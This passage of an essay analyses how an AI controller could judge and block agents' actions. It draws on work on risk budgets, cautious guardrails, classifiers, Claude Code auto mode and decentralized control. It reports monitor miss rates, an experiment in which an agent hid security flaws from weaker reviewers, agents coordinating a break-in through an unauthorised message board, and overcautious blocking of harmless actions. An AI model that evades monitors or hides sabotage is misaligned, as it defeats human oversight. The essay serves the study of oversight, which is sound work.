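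Closing the room also affects a person differently. Gu and Zhu's agent has no aim except reaching its goal, so it loses nothing if the controller keeps it out. A person might want to be in the room for its own sake. A controller designed to refuse her as seldom as possible could keep her out because of what it expects her to ask for inside, and it would have to study her closely to predict that. The most permissive controller might refuse her more often, but it would let her in.

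## Judging under uncertainty

The most permissive safe controller can fix its rules in advance because it knows every possible outcome of each action. A controller of a whole society would know much less. It could gather evidence about an action and estimate how likely it is to do harm, but it would still have to decide how low that estimate must be to permit the action.

### Why rare harm makes caution expensive

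Suppose agents propose a billion actions a day, one in a million is harmful, and the judge is right about 99.9% of the harmful actions and 99.9% of the harmless ones. An average day would then look like this:

| Proposed actions | Allowed | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 harmful | 1 | 999 |
| 999,999,000 harmless | 998,999,001 | 999,999 |

The judge makes one false pass and about a million false blocks. Only about one in a thousand of the actions it blocks is harmful, so a person whose action is blocked is almost certainly innocent. The judge makes mistakes at the same rate on harmful and harmless actions, but there are a million times as many harmless ones. For half of the blocked actions to be harmful, the judge could wrongly block only about one harmless action in a million.

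Whether stopping one harmful action justifies a thousand false blocks depends on the harm. If each false block delays somebody by a minute, a thousand of them add up to about 17 hours. That is a small loss for preventing a murder but a large one for preventing a bicycle theft. If the harm were a catastrophe, the delay would be easily justified, but the one harmful action that gets through each day would be intolerable.

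### Spending a risk budget

For catastrophes, it makes more sense to set a total risk budget and divide it among the actions. If people accept a 1% chance of catastrophe per year and agents take 365 billion actions a year, each action's equal share is a risk of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁴, or one in 37 trillion. The chance that at least one action causes a catastrophe can't exceed the sum of the individual chances, so this limit keeps the yearly risk within 1% even if the risks are correlated.

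A budget of 1% a year is not very cautious, since it adds up to a 63% chance of catastrophe over a century. No one can tell from experience whether the controller is keeping to it, either. If every action carried exactly its share of the risk, a catastrophe would happen about once a century, so decades without one would prove little. The controller has to estimate risks from its understanding of the world.

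Giving every action an equal share of the risk budget wastes most of it. Suppose the year's actions include a thousand medical research projects, each with a risk of one in a million, and every other action is about as dangerous as opening a bottle of Coke, with a risk of 10⁻¹⁷. Under equal shares, the controller blocks all the research and uses less than a thousandth of its budget. It could have allowed everything at a total risk of about 0.1%.

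When the risk budget can't cover every action, the controller should compare each action's value with the risk it uses up. For example, it might have a risk budget of 1% for three projects.

| Project | Value | Risk | Value per 0.1% of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 0.9% | 8.9 |
| B | 60 | 0.4% | 15 |
| C | 50 | 0.5% | 10 |

If the controller picks the most valuable project first, it approves A and has too little left for B or C. Together, B and C use the same 0.9% and are worth 110. In general, the controller can rank actions by value per unit of risk and approve them in order until one doesn't fit. It then loses at most the value of that one action compared with the best possible selection, which hardly matters when there are billions of small actions.

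The controller can do this without seeing all the year's proposals at once. It can set a minimum ratio of value to risk and allow any action above it, raising the minimum if the risk budget is running out too quickly. But somebody has to decide what each action is worth, and agents will exaggerate the value of their own. A controller that ranks people's projects by value also has much more influence over their lives than one that only looks for danger.

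### When more thought is worth the wait

The controller can often improve an estimate by thinking for longer. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald argued around 1990 that a machine should treat thinking as an action with its own benefits and drawbacks. It should keep deliberating as long as the expected improvement in its decision outweighs the harm from delay, and stop when further thinking can't change the decision.

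Suppose an action is worth 100 if it is harmless and does damage worth 1,000,000 if it is harmful. A controller that has to answer immediately should allow it if the probability of harm is below about one in ten thousand. The table shows how much delay would be worth accepting for a study that determines with certainty whether the action is harmful.

| Probability of harm | Best answer without a study | Value of the study |
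|---|---|---|
| One in a billion | Allow | 0.001 |
| One in a million | Allow | 1 |
| One in ten thousand | Either | About 100 |
| One in two | Block | 50 |
| 99.9% | Block | 0.1 |

If the study causes a delay that loses 2 units of value, the controller should allow the actions in the top two rows, block the one in the bottom row, and study only the doubtful cases. For ordinary harms, this counts against the objection's second premise, because the controller can answer most proposals well without working out all their consequences.

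If the possible damage is catastrophic, say a million billion instead of a million, the controller can't allow even the one-in-a-billion action without a study, so the study is worth nearly the full 100. More actions become doubtful cases as the possible damage grows.

Deciding whether to think also takes thought, which could lead to an endless regress. Russell and Wefald avoided this by roughly estimating what the next piece of computation would achieve. With this method, one more step may look worthless even when ten more would change the answer.

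### How quickly evidence adds up

In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald developed the *sequential test*, a method for deciding between two possibilities, here "harmful" and "harmless", when evidence arrives one piece at a time.

1. Start with a total of zero.
2. After each observation, work out how many times more likely that observation is if the action is harmful than if it is harmless. Add the natural logarithm of this ratio to the total.
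3. Block the action if the total reaches an upper limit, and allow it if the total falls to a lower limit. Otherwise, make another observation.

To keep the error rate in each direction at a small value *e*, the judge sets the limits at about ±ln(1/*e*). If each observation moves the total towards the correct limit by an average of *D*, the test takes about ln(1/*e*)/*D* observations. *D* is the information per observation, measured in *nats*. A quick check that is right 74% of the time, for both harmful and harmless actions, gives about 0.5 nats.

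| Error rate | Average number of observations at 0.5 nats each |
|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 14 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 28 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 41 |
| 10⁻¹² | 55 |

A judge can therefore become a thousand times more accurate by making about 14 more observations, even if each is a poor check on its own. Suppose that one proposed action in a million would cause a catastrophe. Reducing an action's risk from that level to one in 37 trillion, a factor of about 37 million, takes about 35 observations. If each takes a millisecond, the agent waits 35 milliseconds. The objection's second premise looks much weaker if such observations are available.

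### Errors that more evidence doesn't remove

Wald's calculation assumes that the observations are independent, so that each one adds new information. Running the same check on the same plan 28 times adds no information after the first run. Different checks can also fail together if they rely on the same mistaken model of the world. If the controller's model of chemistry wrongly implies that a compound is harmless, every check that uses that model will give the same wrong answer.

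Suppose one harmful action in ten thousand exploits an error of this kind and passes every check. After 14 observations the judge misses about 0.11% of harmful actions, and after 28 it misses about 0.0101%. More observations can't reduce the rate below 0.01%. The real rate could be much higher, because agents who find the error will choose actions that exploit it.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes mathematically how a reasoner can learn from evidence and where that learning can fail. The reasoner starts with a list of theories about the world and revises their probabilities as evidence comes in. If the true theory is on the list and the observations are independent, the logarithm of the odds in its favour over any rival grows at a steady average rate. If it isn't on the list, the reasoner ends up believing whichever theories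 best match the observations. Such a theory could match nearly everything the reasoner has seen and still be wrong about the one reaction that matters.

### Listening to the most cautious plausible theory

Bengio and colleagues propose a controller that can judge actions before it knows which theory is true. They compare the problem to a committee of wise people in which one member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which one. A majority vote can overrule that member, but if the committee acts on the highest estimate of danger that any member gives, it can't underestimate the danger.

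If any single theory could block an action, the controller would approve very little, so Bengio and colleagues exclude theories that the evidence has made too unlikely. The controller ranks the theories from most to least probable. It keeps each one whose probability is at least a set fraction of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it.

| Theory | Probability after the evidence | Chance of harm if the theory is true |
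|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.1% |
| B | 30% | 0.1% |
| C | 9% | 40% |
| D | 1% | 90% |

The average chance of harm, weighted by the probability of each theory, is 4.6%. With a cut-off of 5%, the controller keeps theory C, which has 9 of the 99 percentage points of probability counted so far, and drops theory D, which has 1 of all 100. It therefore treats the action as having a 40% chance of causing harm. With a cut-off of 0.5%, it also keeps D and treats the chance of harm as 90%.

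Bengio and colleagues prove that this estimate is safe with any desired level of confidence if the cut-off is low enough. For 99% confidence, the cut-off must be less than 1% of the probability that the controller gave the true theory before seeing any evidence. The true theory then has at least a 99% chance of staying on the list permanently, in which case the controller never underestimates the danger. The result holds even if the observations aren't independent, but only if the true theory was on the original list.

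The theorem also shows why such a controller could be very restrictive. If it starts with a million equally likely theories, 99% confidence requires a cut-off below one in a hundred million, so the controller can block an action because of an extremely unlikely theory. For independent observations, a simpler rule is to use the theory with the largest product of probability and chance of harm, which is C in the table. With enough evidence, this rule never underestimates the danger either, but the theorem doesn't specify how much evidence is enough.

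To test these rules, Bengio and colleagues simulated a slot machine with ten levers. The agent knew ten yes-or-no features of each lever but not which features raised the reward, so there were 1,024 possibilities. If any single reward exceeded a set limit, the machine exploded and the game ended. The agent preferred levers with high rewards, so its aims conflicted with safety. A guardrail blocked any lever whose estimated chance of causing an explosion was too high.

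The guardrail blocked almost everything when the cut-off was very low, so the agent rarely died but earned little. When the cut-off was close to 100%, it blocked very little and the agent often died. At cut-offs in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that averaged over the theories, sometimes a little better and sometimes worse. The cautious rule didn't offer a clearly better trade-off between safety and reward in this test, although it comes with a guarantee that averaging lacks.

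Even a guardrail that used the true probabilities let many agents die when it allowed a 10% risk on each pull. A game lasted up to 25 pulls, and taking a 10% risk 25 times gives a 93% chance of an explosion. A controller that limits the risk of each action therefore also has to track the total risk.

Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem. Some simple theories may fit any amount of evidence and still imply that harmless actions are harmful, and nobody has proved a limit on how much this would hamper an agent. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor could help by demonstrating harmless behaviour. Finding the most cautious plausible theory for each action also takes a lot of computation, so they propose training neural networks in advance to estimate the answer quickly. This would make the controller fast, but the networks' errors would weaken the guarantee.

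### Letting experience set the level of caution

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) describes a controller that becomes stricter after harm and more lenient after a period without it. An agent proposes several actions, always including a harmless fallback such as doing nothing, and scores how useful each would be. A panel of overseers, which may be weaker AI models, also scores each action. The more an action's overseer scores differ from the fallback's, the larger its penalty. The system multiplies each penalty by a weight, subtracts the result from the action's usefulness score, and picks the action with the highest total. The weight sets how cautious the system is.

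After each action, the system adjusts the weight. With a target of 5% harmful actions and a typical setting, a harmful action raises the weight by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen harmless actions cancel one harmful action, so the weight stays level when 5% of actions are harmful. Overman and Bayati prove that the average rate of harm can exceed the target by at most an amount inversely proportional to the number of actions, even if an adversary chooses the situations the agent faces. The proof assumes that the fallback is harmless, that the overseers give every other action at least some penalty, and that the system finds out how much harm each action did.

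Under the proposal, a better judge can also be less restrictive. If no action is more than 1 point more useful than the fallback, and the overseers give every harmful action a penalty of at least 0.5, then a weight of 2 on the penalty is enough to rule out all the harmful actions. An honest plan that is 0.6 points more useful than the fallback and gets a penalty of 0.1 still beats the fallback by 0.4. If the overseers are worse at recognising harm and give some harmful actions a penalty of only 0.1, the weight may have to be 10, and the honest plan then loses to the fallback by 0.4. A superintelligent controller that recognised harm very reliably could therefore allow much more than a weaker one with the same standard of safety.

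Overman and Bayati tried the method on 300 real software problems. The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote three solutions to each problem, using a different amount of effort for each. Half the time, it had instructions to hide a security flaw in the most thorough one. It always wrote the quickest solution honestly, and that solution served as the fallback. Ten copies of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reviewed each solution, and each copy saw only four other files from the project.

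| Setting | Solutions chosen that had a planted flaw | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the fallback | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The rate of planted flaws stayed close to the target, as the theorem predicts, but keeping it there removed most of the agent's advantage over the fallback. Without oversight, the agent solved 17 percentage points more of the problems than the fallback did, and at the 5% target it kept only 2.3 of those points. Some of the loss was unavoidable because many of the best solutions contained planted flaws, but the reviewers were also too weak to identify all of those without planted flaws.

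Oversight reduced performance less in a text adventure game where players can lie, steal and betray. Without oversight, 21.5% of the agent's actions were avoidable violations, and its average score was 54.0 points. With a target of 15%, violations fell to 12.7% and the average score was 55.5. With a target of 5%, violations fell to 6.2%, but the score also fell to 39.5.

The method learns only from harm that has already happened, so it can't learn from a catastrophe that ends the world. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that it is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes. The theorem still holds if the system learns about each harm after a limited delay, but slow harms remain a problem. If a harm takes ten years to appear and agents take a billion actions a day, 3.65 trillion more actions go ahead before the system can respond. Random mistakes in reporting harm average out over time, but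 a consistent mistake, such as always overlooking one kind of harm, can keep the true rate of harm above the target forever.

### Letting the agent decide when to ask

A controller could save time if agents asked for a judgement only when they needed one. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models this as a game between an AI agent and a human overseer. At each step, the agent chooses to act alone or ask, and the human simultaneously chooses to trust the agent or check it. The human can correct the action or shut the agent down only if the agent asks and the human checks.

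Overman and Bayati prove that if the agent gains by acting alone instead of asking, the human doesn't lose by it, provided two conditions hold. First, whenever only one of them changes strategy, a single shared quantity must change by exactly as much as that player's own payoff. Second, the human must get no separate benefit from being asked. Both conditions hold if the agent and the human receive the same reward, with penalties for unsafe actions, asking and checking. In that case, if some safe way of working together exists, there is also one that uses the least possible oversight, and neither side can reduce the oversight further by itself without giving up safety.

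In the main experiment, two language models with about 30 billion parameters each learned to play the agent and its human overseer. They practised on 114 office and household tasks, such as giving guests access to a smart lock, and then faced 30 new ones. At risky steps, the agent learned to ask 99.4% of the time and the overseer to check 99.8% of the time. At safe steps, the rates were 3.9% and 2.7%.

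When harm is rare, even this seemingly very selective agent would ask about many safe actions. Of the billion actions in the first example, a thousand are risky. The agent would ask about 994 of the risky actions and 39 million of the safe ones, and it would take about six risky actions without asking. The models learned from scenarios in which the designers had already marked the risky steps and set a penalty for each. Nobody has tested the method with human overseers.

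The design also depends on the agent's cooperation, since the human can't stop an agent that doesn't ask. Overman and Bayati chose this so they could study when an agent would want to defer. The Sysop could use a similar design to save time with honest inhabitants, but it would still need to watch the others.

### How well present checks perform

AI companies already run automatic judges on a large scale, though for much narrower tasks than the Sysop's. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses classifiers to detect conversations about making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an early version of these classifiers raised the refusal rate on 5,000 ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

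*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version that used only 3.5% as much computation as the paper's version of the older system. If the older system still added about 24% to the computation needed to run the model, the new one would add less than 1%. When the new system ran alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 on real traffic in December 2025, a first check that used little computation sent about 5.5% of requests on for closer examination, and the system then flagged 0.05% of all requests for refusal. Testers made about 198,000 attempts to get dangerous answers past it and found one serious weakness.

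These classifiers read text and look for a few specified dangers, so they don't have to forecast what people will do with an answer. They show that a judge can run on little computation when its designers can describe the harm in advance. Even so, refusing 0.05% of a billion requests means 500,000 refusals, and if dangerous requests are rare, most of those refusals affect people who have done nothing wrong.

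Cunningham and colleagues also found a partial remedy for shared errors. One of their checks was a *probe*, a simple calculation on the protected model's internal activity, and the others were separate language models that read the conversation. The separate models' scores agreed more closely with each other than with the probe's, and combining the probe with one of these models caught more attacks than combining two of the models. Adding a judge that works in a different way therefore helps more than adding another copy of the same judge.

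Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, can run commands on a user's computer, and it originally asked the user to approve most of them. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of these requests. Anthropic therefore built *auto mode*, in which a classifier approves or blocks commands. Auto mode lets the agent read files and edit the user's own project without a check. A fast filter examines all other actions, and a slower check reasons about those it flags. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data elsewhere.

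| Check | Harmless actions blocked | Real cases missed | Artificial cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed about 95% of the false blocks but let more harmful actions through. Because there were only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could easily be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who had said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed change to the code) had not agreed to overwrite the project's history. Computing the consequences more thoroughly would not have prevented these mistakes, because the classifier lacked information about what the user wanted.

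False blocks in auto mode cause fairly little disruption, because the agent learns why the classifier blocked the action and usually finds another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it asks the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that the checks may slightly increase cost and delay but doesn't give a figure for either.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users were approving 97% of requests by August 2026, when the company announced that auto mode would become the default on most of its plans. Nearly all of those requests may have been harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that people were careless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one request in each session with an obviously dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while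 the classifier stopped 89% of them. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than usual. The figures also come from a company reporting on its own product. But the experiment suggests that asking people to approve every small step is slow and unsafe. The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, so people seem to pay more attention when they judge a whole plan.

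Error rates depend heavily on the cases tested. On attacks designed by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after improvements. By contrast, besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test with 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios, in which auto mode missed 81.0% of harmful actions and blocked 19.8% of harmless ones. A controller's error rate on everyday actions is therefore a weak predictor of its error rate on hard ones.

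If a judge misses 11% of dangerous actions, as the classifier in Anthropic's experiment did, an action it approves is about nine times less likely to be dangerous than an unchecked one. To meet the risk budget, that likelihood must fall by a factor of about 37 million. Eight such checks would be enough if they were independent, since nine to the eighth power is about 43 million. If each also blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, and any one could refuse permission, together they would block about 3%. But if the eight checks were copies of the same model, they would miss many of the same actions, and the likelihood could fall by a factor much closer to nine than to 37 million.

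## Many agents at once

A judge that assessed each action correctly on its own could still allow a catastrophe, because individually harmless actions can combine to cause one, as with the chemical and the rented room. The people involved need not have planned it or even know of one another.

### A crash made of ordinary orders

On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell steeply within minutes and then recovered most of the loss. Sotala and Yampolskiy report that rapid automated trading contributed to this *flash crash*. Selling shares is legal and normally harmless, so a controller that judged each order separately would have had little reason to stop any of them.

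Such orders can set one another off. In a made-up market, ten investors each have a program that sells their shares if the price falls too far. One program sells after a fall of 1%, another after 2%, and so on up to 10%, and each sale lowers the price by another percentage point. An ordinary dip of 1% triggers one sale, which triggers the next, until the price is down 11%. Each order makes sense for its investor and moves the price by only one point. A controller can foresee the crash only if it knows how all the other programs will respond.

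Stock exchanges protect themselves by suspending trading when prices fall too far. They only have to measure the whole market, not judge individual orders, but everybody has to wait, including traders who had nothing to do with the fall.

Agents can also work together deliberately. According to METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, OpenAI's agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

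### Ten agents and one reservoir

Suppose ten agents draw water from a reservoir that can safely supply 100 units a day. If each asks for 15, every request is harmless by itself, but together the requests exceed the limit by 50.

The controller could give each agent a fixed quota of 10. A small judge at each pump can enforce the quota instantly, without consulting anybody, and the total can never exceed 100. But suppose one day Dora needs 30 units to save her crops and the other nine agents want only 2 each. Together they would use 48 units, less than half the limit, yet Dora's judge blocks 20 of her 30. The agents draw only 28 units, although they could safely have drawn another 72.

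A central ledger of all withdrawals avoids this false block, because it shows that Dora's 30 units fit. But every agent, including the nine who want only 2 units, has to contact the ledger before every withdrawal and wait while the signal travels there and back.

Database engineers have the same problem when many customers buy from one stock of goods. The most common solution is to *lock* a record while somebody is changing it, so everyone else has to wait. O'Neil (1986), in *The Escrow Transactional Method*, proposed setting a quantity aside instead.

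Suppose Dora reserves 30 units for a pump that will run all afternoon but may stop early. The ledger now holds a range, since between 70 and 100 units will remain. Emil can reserve 60, which will fit whatever Dora does. That leaves between 10 and 100, so the controller has to refuse Farah's request for 20, even though it would fit if Dora left 10 of her units unused. In return, everyone with a reservation can use it at any time, whatever the others do. This is useful for actions that nobody can safely interrupt, such as a heart transplant, where the surgeon could reserve blood and electricity before removing the old heart.

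Making a reservation still means contacting the ledger. A controller could avoid most of this contact by keeping the quotas but letting judges transfer units between agents. Each agent starts with 10 units in a local account and draws on it without contacting the ledger. When Dora's account runs out, her judge asks the others for spare units and gets 8 each from two neighbours and 4 from another. Each neighbour's judge deducts the units before Dora's judge adds them, so the accounts never hold more than 100 units in total. If a message gets lost, some water goes unused for a while, but nobody overdraws.

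| Method | What Dora gets | Who waits |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed quotas | 10 units | Nobody |
| Central ledger | 30 units | Everyone, at every withdrawal |
| Movable quotas | 30 units | Dora, once |

If the controller can predict what people will need, it can move the units overnight, and then even Dora doesn't wait. Waiting becomes common only when the reservoir is nearly exhausted. For example, with 5 units left, one in each of five accounts, an agent who wants 3 has to collect from at least two others. Most delays therefore happen near the limit, when checking matters most. Agents would have a reason to hoard, though, because whoever holds spare units never waits.

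A controller could also divide a risk budget in this way. Each local judge could use its own share of the year's 1% and ask for more when it ran out. But this assumes that each action's risk can be judged separately. One judge might approve the chemical and another the room, each recording a negligible risk, and the total would omit the risk that the two are used together to make a bomb.

### When the judges lose contact

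A storm cuts the cable that carries messages between the judges on the north and south banks of the reservoir. The northern judge has just let somebody draw 60 units, and an agent in the south now asks for 60. With the cable cut, the southern judge can't tell whether anyone in the north has drawn water. If it allows the request, the total may reach 120. If it refuses, it may block a harmless withdrawal. If it waits for the cable to be repaired, the agent has to wait too.

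The general result, known as the *CAP theorem*, is that no system can guarantee consistency, availability and partition tolerance all at once. Gilbert and Lynch proved it in 2002, in *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services*, for a piece of data that several machines share. *Consistency* means that the machines answer as if a single machine were handling all requests one at a time. *Availability* means that every request to a working machine eventually gets a response. *Partition tolerance* means that the system keeps its guarantees even if the network loses any number of messages. The proof resembles the story of the cable. One side records a new value, all messages to the other side get lost, and anyone who later reads the value there gets the old one.

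This definition of availability sets no deadline, so machines need clocks rather than a faster judge. Gilbert and Lynch showed that machines without clocks can't guarantee both a response and a consistent answer, even when every message arrives, because they can't tell a lost message from a slow one. Machines that have clocks and know how long a message can take can wait long enough for one round trip. If no reply comes, they can conclude that a message was lost, and only then answer from local information.

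A controller could do the same, using the ledger while the cable works and local quotas when it fails, provided both banks had already agreed how to divide the remaining water. A database that can't read the current balance has no correct answer to give, but a controller can refuse the withdrawal. A break in communication then makes the controller more restrictive without making it unsafe.

*The CAP theorem*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Washington, warns that the theorem depends on specific definitions and that engineers often misread it as a reason to give up consistency. If the judges have clocks, they must choose between consistency and availability only when messages go missing. The rest of the time they can give consistent answers, and agents wait only as long as the signals take to travel.

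### Rules that need no consultation

Separate judges can enforce some rules without ever consulting one another. Bailis, Fekete and colleagues (2014) showed exactly which rules in *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems (Extended Version)*. In their test, two copies of the same records each accept any change that obeys the rule as far as that copy shows, and the copies later merge. If the merged records always obey the rule, the machines can work separately. Otherwise, no design can guarantee the rule unless the machines sometimes wait for one another, refuse changes that look acceptable locally (as fixed quotas do), or never combine their records.

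The table applies this test to rules that a controller might enforce.

| Rule | Action | Must the judges consult? |
|---|---|---|
| At most 100 units drawn in total | Drawing water | Yes |
| At most 100 units drawn in total | Returning water | No |
| No two houses share a number | Choosing a particular number | Yes |
| No two houses share a number | Accepting any unused number | No |
| At least one doctor is on duty | Going off duty | Yes |
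| Nobody owns a certain poison | Anything | No |

Agents who accept any unused house number don't have to wait, because each judge can hand out numbers from its own range. Judges can enforce a ban on a poison without consulting each other, because merging two sets of records that don't contain the poison can't produce one that does. But they do have to consult each other to enforce a ban on having both the chemical and the room, because one judge may approve the chemical while another approves the room, and only the merged records show both.

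Gilbert and Lynch, and Bailis and colleagues, proved their results for databases, so applying them to a controller of agents is an inference. It seems reasonable for totals and permits, which a controller would keep in records much like a database's. The inference is weaker for physical harm, because a controller's records may not match what is happening in the world.

Bailis and colleagues also measured how much coordination slows a database down. On eight servers, transactions that each changed a single record ran at more than 12 million a second without coordination and about 1.1 million with it. When each transaction changed records on several servers, the coordinated rate fell by a further factor of more than a thousand. Coordination is much slower over long distances. If machines in Virginia and Oregon have to agree on each change to a record before the next one, they can change that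 record about 12 times a second. With data centres in eight regions around the world, they can change it about twice a second.

Careful design can avoid most of this. A standard database test, which imitates a wholesale supplier, has twelve rules, ten of which need no coordination. The other two require consecutive order numbers. Bailis and colleagues let each order go ahead under a temporary number and assigned the real one at the last moment, on a single server. Their system spent about 0.2% of its processing time waiting to assign numbers, and with 200 servers it handled 12.7 million orders a second, 25 times the best earlier result. Similarly, a controller might judge most of a plan locally and consult other judges only about the step that uses a shared resource.

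These methods protect only the rules somebody has written down. If nobody thought to forbid combining the chemical and the room, the merged records will show no violation. Bailis and colleagues also note that no algorithm can apply their test to every possible program, so a controller might have to assume that an unfamiliar rule requires consultation.

### Planning with separate information

Rules about totals are easy because the controller can ignore nearly everything except one number. In general, it may have to consider the agents' states together, and the possible combinations multiply as the furnaces' states did. A hundred agents with ten possible states each have 10^100 joint states.

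Planning is even harder when each agent has different information. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) analysed a planner who decides in advance what several agents should do, when each will act only on its own observations. One of their examples is two robots pushing a box together without stopping to talk. Suppose each robot can observe only whether the box is slipping, and can either push or wait. Its plan has to specify an action for every sequence of observations it might have made so far.

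| Steps | Possible sequences for each robot | Possible pairs of plans |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 14 | about 268 million |
| 5 | 62 | about 2 × 10³⁷ |
| 10 | 2,046 | more than 10¹²³¹ |

Bernstein and colleagues proved that with two or more agents, deciding whether a good enough plan exists is *NEXP-complete*. Unlike the NP-hard problems in earlier sections, this one provably has no polynomial-time method. In the worst case it most likely takes doubly exponential time, meaning the exponent itself grows exponentially, as in the last column.

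The proof turns a tiling puzzle into a planning problem. The puzzle is to decide whether a set of patterned tiles can cover a large grid when only certain tiles may lie next to each other. In the planning problem, two squares of the grid are picked at random. Each of two agents learns the position of only one square and has to name a tile for it, and the agents fail if their tiles don't fit. They can be sure of success only if both work from the same correct tiling of the whole grid. Forty coin tosses are enough to pick two squares from a grid of about a million squares, so a small planning problem can represent a very large puzzle.

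A channel that makes all observations public removes the difficulty of agents having separate information. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that this turns the problem back into a centralised one. If the planner also sees the complete state, planning takes polynomial time in the number of states. This is a mathematical argument for a controller with sensors everywhere, but with 10^100 joint states, even polynomial-time planning would take too long.

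More limited communication may not help in the worst case. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, found that communication didn't change the worst-case difficulty of any class of problem they studied, presumably because agents who can't share everything also have to plan what to share. They found easier classes, some solvable in polynomial time, among problems where each agent affects and observes its surroundings independently of the others.

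How much this matters depends on what the controller does. An AI Nanny that directed a huge number of robots would often have to plan for machines with separate information, but it could settle for a suboptimal plan. A controller that only judges other agents' actions doesn't have to find the best plan for them. For example, the reservoir's quotas are safe even though nobody has worked out the best way to use the water.

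Local judges can also run into problems that more computation can't solve. Suppose a laboratory forbids anyone to open its store after the alarm has sounded. One guard logs each opening and another logs each alarm, but neither has a clock. If the logs show one opening and one alarm, comparing them won't reveal which came first. Tripakis (2001), in *Undecidable problems of decentralized observation and control*, studied whether combined records like these are always enough to tell if a system has behaved properly. An algorithm can answer this question for any system with finitely many states if there is one observer, but no algorithm can answer it for every such system if there are two or more. Tripakis showed that a related problem of decentralised control is also undecidable.

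The difficulty comes from allowing event sequences of unlimited length, so a finite horizon removes it. Giving both guards accurate clocks would also help because they could then merge their logs in the right order. Cabasino, Giua and colleagues studied a related arrangement in which local sites report to a coordinator. They proved that two properties of this kind are decidable, and worked out when the sites must synchronise for the coordinator to detect any illegal behaviour immediately. Local judges could work alone between those times.

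### Shields for groups of robots

Engineers have built small controllers for several agents at once. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) used controllers called shields to keep robots from colliding while they learned to reach their targets. When two robots stand side by side, staying still can be safe for the left one, and moving left can be safe for the right one if the other moves out of the way. But if the left one stays while the right one moves left, they crash, so the controller has to judge the two actions together.

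A *central shield* does this for all the robots and, when it has to intervene, changes as few robots' actions as possible. In this case it makes the right robot stay.

*Factored shields* use a separate shield for each block of the map. A robot can cross a border only if both the shield it is leaving and the one it is joining approve the move. Otherwise it stays put, and the shields are designed to handle that case.

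ElSayed-Aly and colleagues tested both designs with two robots on four maps. A robot gained 100 points for reaching its target and lost points for moves and collisions. The table gives average scores after training.

| Map | No shield | Central shield | Factored shields |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 89.5 | 93.9 | 93.7 |
| Pentagon | 89.0 | 88.4 | 84.9 |
| MIT | 30.4 | 73.9 | 38.0 |
| SUNY | 84.8 | 88.4 | 83.8 |

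Neither kind of shield allowed any collisions, while the unshielded robots had some on every map. The central shield also raised the score on three of the four maps, so preventing harm did not make the robots less effective overall. Factored shields did slightly worse than the central shield on three maps and much worse on the other, partly because robots sometimes had to wait at borders.

Penalizing collisions more heavily worked less well than using shields. With a simpler learning method, higher penalties didn't eliminate collisions, and on two of the maps the robots learned to give up on their targets to avoid the risk. Higher penalties restricted these robots more than a controller that stepped in only when necessary.

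But ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not build a central shield for more than two robots on these maps, because the computation grows exponentially with the number of robots. As with combinations of actions, a much faster computer could handle only a few more robots.

With factored shields, four robots in a different, more open environment never collided in two tests of 20,000 training runs each. Without shields, they collided about 207 times in one test and 14,419 times in the other, though in the latter they scored higher than they did with shields.

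Dividing the work by place is effective here because robots collide only when they are close together. The designers also divided the maps by hand, and the system had every robot's location. But many harms that a controller has to prevent don't depend on agents being close together. The chemical might be in one city and the room in another, and any of the ten agents can empty the reservoir.

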